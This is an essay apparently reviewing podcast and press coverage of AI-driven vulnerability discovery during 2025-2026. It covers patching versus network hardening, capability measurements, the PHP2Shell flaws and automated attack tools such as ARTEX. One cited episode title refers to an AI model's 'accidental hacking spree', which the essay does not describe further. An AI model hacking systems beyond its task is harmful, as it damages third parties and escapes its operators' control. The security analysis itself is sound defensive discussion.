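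Kettle's most important discovery was that some servers use the same code to read requests and responses, so an attacker can put features meant only for responses into a request. The model suggested this, and Kettle recognised how widely it applied and checked it. "Neither of us would have discovered it alone," he wrote.

A smaller experiment bears on Arkin's reply. Kettle asked models to reinvent a technique of his that he had never published. The best models available at the time failed completely on a general question and succeeded 5% of the time on a carefully narrowed one. When he added a hint, the older trick that had led him to the idea, the rate fell back to zero because the models copied it too literally. Just before publication, he tried the same hint on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the success rate rose to 30%.

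A year after #801, something like an AI James Kettle existed, but Kettle himself had to build it. Wilson interviewed him about it in Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026). According to the episode notes, AI can come up with original attacks, but listeners shouldn't expect "an army of robot hackers" from a single prompt.

### Were the models levelling off?

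During the Provos discussion on #836, Wilson told Gray he was starting to feel that model capabilities were flattening out. He couldn't tell Opus 4.6 from 4.7, or GPT-5.4 from 5.5, but adding a good harness made an obvious difference. He called this anecdotal and expected some new development to restart progress eventually. Gray said it would be interesting to see if Wilson was right, because putting "a few software engineers out of a job" would be a funny place for hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to end up, at least temporarily.

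Wilson was wrong. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks and few involve hunting for flaws, but GPT-6's win over the British test network in December supports the same conclusion.

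Wilson's impression of a plateau is understandable. At METR's rate, two models released two months apart would differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the length of task they can handle, and someone using both for everyday work could miss that. A harness that gives a model a memory and a way to test its guesses makes a difference users can see the same afternoon. Some of the progress also wasn't public yet. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. That acceleration was probably under way when Wilson and Gray were talking, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until November.

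### The autumn of 2026

By autumn the show was mainly mocking the AI companies. In a paid interview published on 29 September, Gray talked with HD Moore, the creator of Metasploit, a framework for writing and running exploits. Risky Business summarised part of the conversation as a comparison between "frontier lab fearmongering" and the alarm when Moore released Metasploit in 2003. Provos had made a similar comparison in April. The comparison is a fair reminder that defenders came to depend on a tool that had frightened people. But people had to find the flaws before Metasploit could be used to exploit them, and the new systems can find flaws themselves.

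In the notes to #862, its latest episode, Risky Business called Anthropic's cryptography papers as disappointing as socks for Christmas. The show was much more worried about tools that attackers were already using. In the notes to #859, it described ARTEX, a penetration testing framework, as having "the makings of an actual crisis". A week later Gray discussed ARTEX with Edward Wu of Dropzone AI, that week's sponsor. According to the notes, the flaws ARTEX exploits "aren't anything new", but its speed and reach let low-skilled attackers try everything and see what works.

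## Does Gray think AI bug finding helps attackers or defenders more?

Gray thinks AI bug finding helps attackers more for now. He didn't put it that bluntly on episode #836 in May 2026, but his argument there depends on it. He thinks AI speeds up attacks far more than it speeds up patching, so organisations should rely less on patching and make their systems harder to reach. He gave no forecast for the longer run, about which Google and DARPA are most optimistic.

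### The argument against "patch faster"

The discussion on Risky Business #836 began with news that American and British officials expected AI to bring a flood of patches and wanted organisations to install them faster. Gray said US agencies had up to three weeks to fix a flaw once CISA listed it as under attack, and that officials wanted to cut this to three days. He called the advice "somewhat magical thinking", because people who could patch faster would probably be doing so already.

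Wilson added that faster patching means less testing, and that some patches introduce bugs of their own. Arkin pointed out that patching within three days conflicts with other security advice. Some people recommend waiting seven days before installing software updates, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into them.

The other half of the argument is that attackers can now work faster. Arkin's example was MOVEit, a file transfer product whose maker, Progress Software, had just patched several flaws. He saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them before the fix. But he thought almost anyone could now use an unrestricted AI model and a suitable harness to turn the patch into an exploit in about ten minutes, a job that used to be too tedious for most attackers. Gray agreed that AI agents had made this trivial, except perhaps for appliances that encrypt their updates. Neither of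 them cited a test. But YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that in November Google found an AI system turning patches into exploits without human help, so the general claim looks right even if ten minutes was a guess.

Gray asked Arkin what should replace the race to patch. Arkin cited the mid-1990s, when skilled attackers could break almost any software and defenders used firewalls to keep them away from it. Gray said this sort of hardening was "100% where it's at". He suggested restricting which internet addresses can connect to a system, or using a product like Tailscale, which puts machines on a private network. He said making yourself a small target would help more than trying to patch everything in three days.

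### cPanel and Copy Fail

Gray's main example was cPanel, a control panel for managing web hosting. Attackers had already compromised about 44,000 cPanel installations, using an exploit that had apparently been in circulation since February. CISA had given federal agencies until 3 May to fix the flaw. Gray asked Arkin how long an attacker with this exploit would need to take over every cPanel installation on the public internet. Arkin said it would take minutes, assuming that there were fewer than 100,000 installations and that the attacker had listed them in advance. If so, deadlines of three days and three weeks are both far too late.

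The cPanel case shows that a patching deadline can't protect anyone from a zero-day. It is weaker evidence about AI, since nobody on the show suggested that AI had found the flaw or written the exploit. A three-day deadline could also still be better than a three-week one. If attackers reach vulnerable servers at a steady rate over the three weeks after a patch comes out, an agency that patches on day three avoids 18 of the 21 days of danger, or 86%. If attackers hit every server in the first hour, it avoids almost nothing. The value of a short deadline therefore depends on how many attackers are as fast as the one Arkin imagined.

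Copy Fail, a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it, fits the argument better because AI did help to find it. Wilson said earlier flaws of this type often depended on lucky timing or a particular version of Linux, whereas this one was a logic error that worked everywhere. A person at Theori, which had come third in AIxCC, noticed something suspicious in the code, and the company's AI tools helped turn it into a complete exploit. Theori then published before the Linux distributions, which package the system for users, had patches ready.

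Gray at first thought this was a case of newcomers using AI to find serious flaws without years of experience in vulnerability research. Wilson didn't want to give Theori "that much of a free pass", since it is a professional security company. Arkin expected many more releases like this, and noted that a three-day clock starts only once there is a patch. Theori's Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie discussed the disclosure with Wilson on the Features podcast. According to Risky Business, "mistakes were made and lessons learned".

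Hardening would have helped only partly with Copy Fail. Network controls can keep strangers off a machine, but they don't help on a server that hundreds of university students share, because any of those students could run the exploit.

### Gray's interest in Knocknoc

Gray sits on the board of Knocknoc, which sells the type of network control he was recommending, and he told listeners this at the time. Knocknoc's product connects a company's login system to its firewalls, which then let people through only after they have logged in. According to the notes for a sponsored *Soap Box* episode about Knocknoc, Gray also helped the company raise its first round of funding through Decibel Partners, an investment firm where he is a founder adviser.

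This is a conflict of interest, but the advice seems to be more than a sales pitch. Arkin proposed network controls before Gray did, and restricting internet addresses doesn't require buying anything from Knocknoc. According to the same Features listing, Gray and Wilson also interviewed Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, about why "patch faster" will only get organisations so far. So at least one senior official in a government Gray had mocked shared his doubts.

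The weakest part of Gray's argument is his claim that people would already be patching faster if they could. He undercut it later in the episode, in the paid interview with Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, when he said that companies with risky equipment didn't change when they knew they would "probably" get hacked, but have changed now that they will "definitely" get hacked. If fear can get companies to harden their networks, it can presumably get some of them to patch sooner too. The description of AI models as "infinity script kiddies" comes from the same passage. The transcript's list of quotations credits it to Atkinson, but in context it is Gray's.

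Hardening also has gaps. An online shop has to accept connections from strangers. Firewalls and remote-access products are themselves software, and attackers have repeatedly broken in through the ones Fortinet makes. In several breaches that Gray and Atkinson discussed, the attackers used stolen access tokens for cloud services and never accessed a company's own computers.

Atkinson's version of hardening deals with some of this by assuming that attackers will get in somewhere. SpecterOps measures the share of an organisation's accounts that offer a route to its most important systems. He said the share is usually 100% and that an organisation could cut it to about 20%, so an intruder who lands on a random account would have a one in five chance of reaching those systems. These were a vendor's round numbers, but the approach doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the attacker will use.

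### The case for defenders

Google and DARPA emphasise what AI can do before an attack. A software maker has the source code, can check every change before release, and can fix a flaw in one place for all its users. If it fixes the flaw before release, nobody has to install a patch. This happened with Big Sleep's first SQLite find, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release.

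On this view, making bugs easier to find should eventually favour the people who write software. When they fix a flaw, attackers who relied on it have to find another, and each fix makes that harder. Walker wrote in July 2025 that AI could "give the advantage back to security defenders". A month later DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the AIxCC systems would give defenders a "much-needed edge" in finding and patching flaws. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and DARPA arranged for all seven to become open source so that maintainers with little money could use them. Attackers can download them too, but they have less use for the part that writes patches.

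The security writer Bruce Schneier gave a gloomier account in October 2025 in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. He wrote it with Gadi Evron and Heather Adkins, the Google executive who had discussed Big Sleep on Risky Business two months earlier. They argued that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely". An AI agent can be useful if it beats human experts in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it isn't a better hacker overall. If it lowers the skill and cost of finding flaws, ordinary criminals can do what only experts could do before.

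The essay relies on AIxCC for evidence and wrongly describes the 54 planted flaws as "new vulnerabilities". But it sets out how defenders might catch up. At first, AI would help researchers find flaws. Companies would then make this routine and build it into software development, so that they fix flaws before release. Finally, organisations might patch the software they had bought without waiting for its maker. The essay calls all this speculation, and notes that customers patching a vendor's product would raise questions about compatibility and liability.

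By February 2026 Schneier was willing to bet on defenders in the long run. In a Google Cloud interview, *How AI can boost defenders* (2026), he said that attackers benefit more in the short term because so much old code is vulnerable and they have no bureaucracy or procurement. But he said that a flaw is gone forever once a defender fixes it, and he imagined AI bug finders inside the tools that turn source code into programs. Daniel Miessler, another security writer, had expected attackers to lead for three to five years, according to Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025). He expected defenders to lead after that because their AI would know more about their own systems.

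Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) why the short term could be difficult. In her group's CyberGym test, AI agents try to produce an input that triggers each of more than 1,500 known flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 triggered about 18% on a single attempt, and Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, about 28%. With 30 attempts per flaw, the rate rose to roughly 67%. The agents also found 35 zero-days, often for a few dollars each.

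Song argued that defenders benefit less than attackers from running the same agents, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to fix them all and then get the fixes installed. She cited an estimate that hospitals take an average of 471 days to do this, compared with the three-day deadline that Gray thought unrealistic. Her long-term answer was to have AI help write software together with a mathematical proof that it is secure, rather than finding and patching flaws afterwards.

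Gray, Schneier and Song therefore agree about the near future. Google and DARPA don't really contradict them, because finding a flaw before release doesn't protect a hospital still running last year's version. Gray and Schneier disagree more sharply about what to do in the meantime. Gray would restrict access to the old software, while Schneier expects automated patching to catch up eventually.

### What happened in 2026

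The flood of patches had arrived by June, when Risky Business' *Microsoft gets owned and 0day'd* linked to a report that Microsoft had broken its monthly record by patching 206 flaws. In August, the notes to #847, *Oops! Claude's accidental hacking spree*, described the bugpocalypse as so chaotic that "Microsoft can't patch fast enough". In May, Gray had stressed his worry about customers installing patches, but now even a company as rich as Microsoft was struggling to produce them.

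The same notes link to a headline about Chrome needing patches twice a week because of AI bug hunting. Chrome is the best counterexample to Gray's claim that patching can't get much faster. Google writes the fixes and the browser updates itself, but few hospitals or factories run software that works this way.

Attackers were slower to use AI bug finding than Gray's argument might suggest. On 10 July, in *What to do 'til the bugpocalypse gets here* (2026), Wilson and Arkin discussed a "late-running" bugpocalypse. According to the episode's notes, AI's offensive abilities were real, but attackers didn't yet seem able to use them fully, which gave defenders some time. Arkin thought the industry was spending too much of that time on fixing individual bugs and not enough on making whole classes of them harmless. According to Risky Business, Wilson later argued in another Features episode that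 counts of fixed bugs mean little because many of the bugs are hard to exploit.

Officials kept pushing for faster patching. CISA shortened patching deadlines for federal agencies in a binding directive, which GRC, producer of the podcast Security Now, discussed in June. Wilson's worry about rushed patches also looks reasonable, because patching was the "likely cause" of America's high-profile outages, according to the November notes to #861.

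#### The PHP flaws

The best test came in October, when researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. News of them leaked before the fixes were ready. The developers released emergency patches on 21 October, and according to the notes to #856, the hosts were watching "to see if the internet burns down".

A day later, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of exploitation attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were still no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The notes to Risky Business #857 concluded that the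 "PHP meteor seems to have missed Earth".

This was a success for AI-assisted discovery, but less clearly one for fast patching. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Sanabria, a security practitioner, thought defenders had "lucked out" because the flaws were very tricky to exploit. None of the public exploits seemed to work, and the two firms that apparently had working ones kept them private.

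Some organisations also did roughly what Gray recommends. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Limiting access protects a public website but also restricts the people who want to use it, so it can only be a stopgap. It makes more sense for the many routers and office appliances that also run PHP, which Sanabria considered low risk as long as strangers couldn't reach them.

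#### Automated attacks

By late autumn the balance looked worse for defenders, mainly because of tools that automate whole attacks. In one Features episode, Gray and The Grugq, an independent security researcher, talked to Nazar Tymoshyk, a former member of Ukraine's national incident response team, about the speed and impact of Russia's AI-powered attacks on his country. The episode's title describes the attacks as "causing chaos". Its notes don't mention newly discovered flaws, so the episode is evidence about AI carrying out attacks rather than finding bugs.

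The same is mostly true of ARTEX. Ladkani (2026), in *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, makes the same point about the tool as Wu did on the show, and adds that it is cheap to use. CISA took a similar view of such tools on 30 November, after responding to "numerous" incidents at government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, also reported that incident response firms had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. In some Canadian cases, attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems. A three-day deadline looks slow against attackers that fast, as Gray had argued.

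Attackers also appear to have used AI to find new flaws in at least one case. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly discovered a zero-day with Cairn, a tool similar to ARTEX, while breaking into several Asian universities.

Gray kept recommending hardening, in a form less demanding for large organisations. On 14 August, in *Soap Box: Zero Trust(ish) Networks* (2026), an episode Knocknoc paid for, he and the company's chief executive, Adam Pointon, argued that companies should apply "zero trust" selectively to their riskiest systems. Zero trust is the principle that a network should check every user and device rather than trust whatever is already inside, and they said that rebuilding an entire network this way had failed as a general plan. By December, official advice had also moved beyond patching. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin,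 2026) reports that the FBI wanted organisations to contain AI attacks automatically and to have a human approve payments.

But ordinary patching still matters against these tools. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX on a server running an outdated version of GitLab, a program for storing and managing source code. ARTEX took control in 35 minutes at a cost of €2. Blocking strangers from reaching the server would probably have prevented the attack, and installing the updates might have too.
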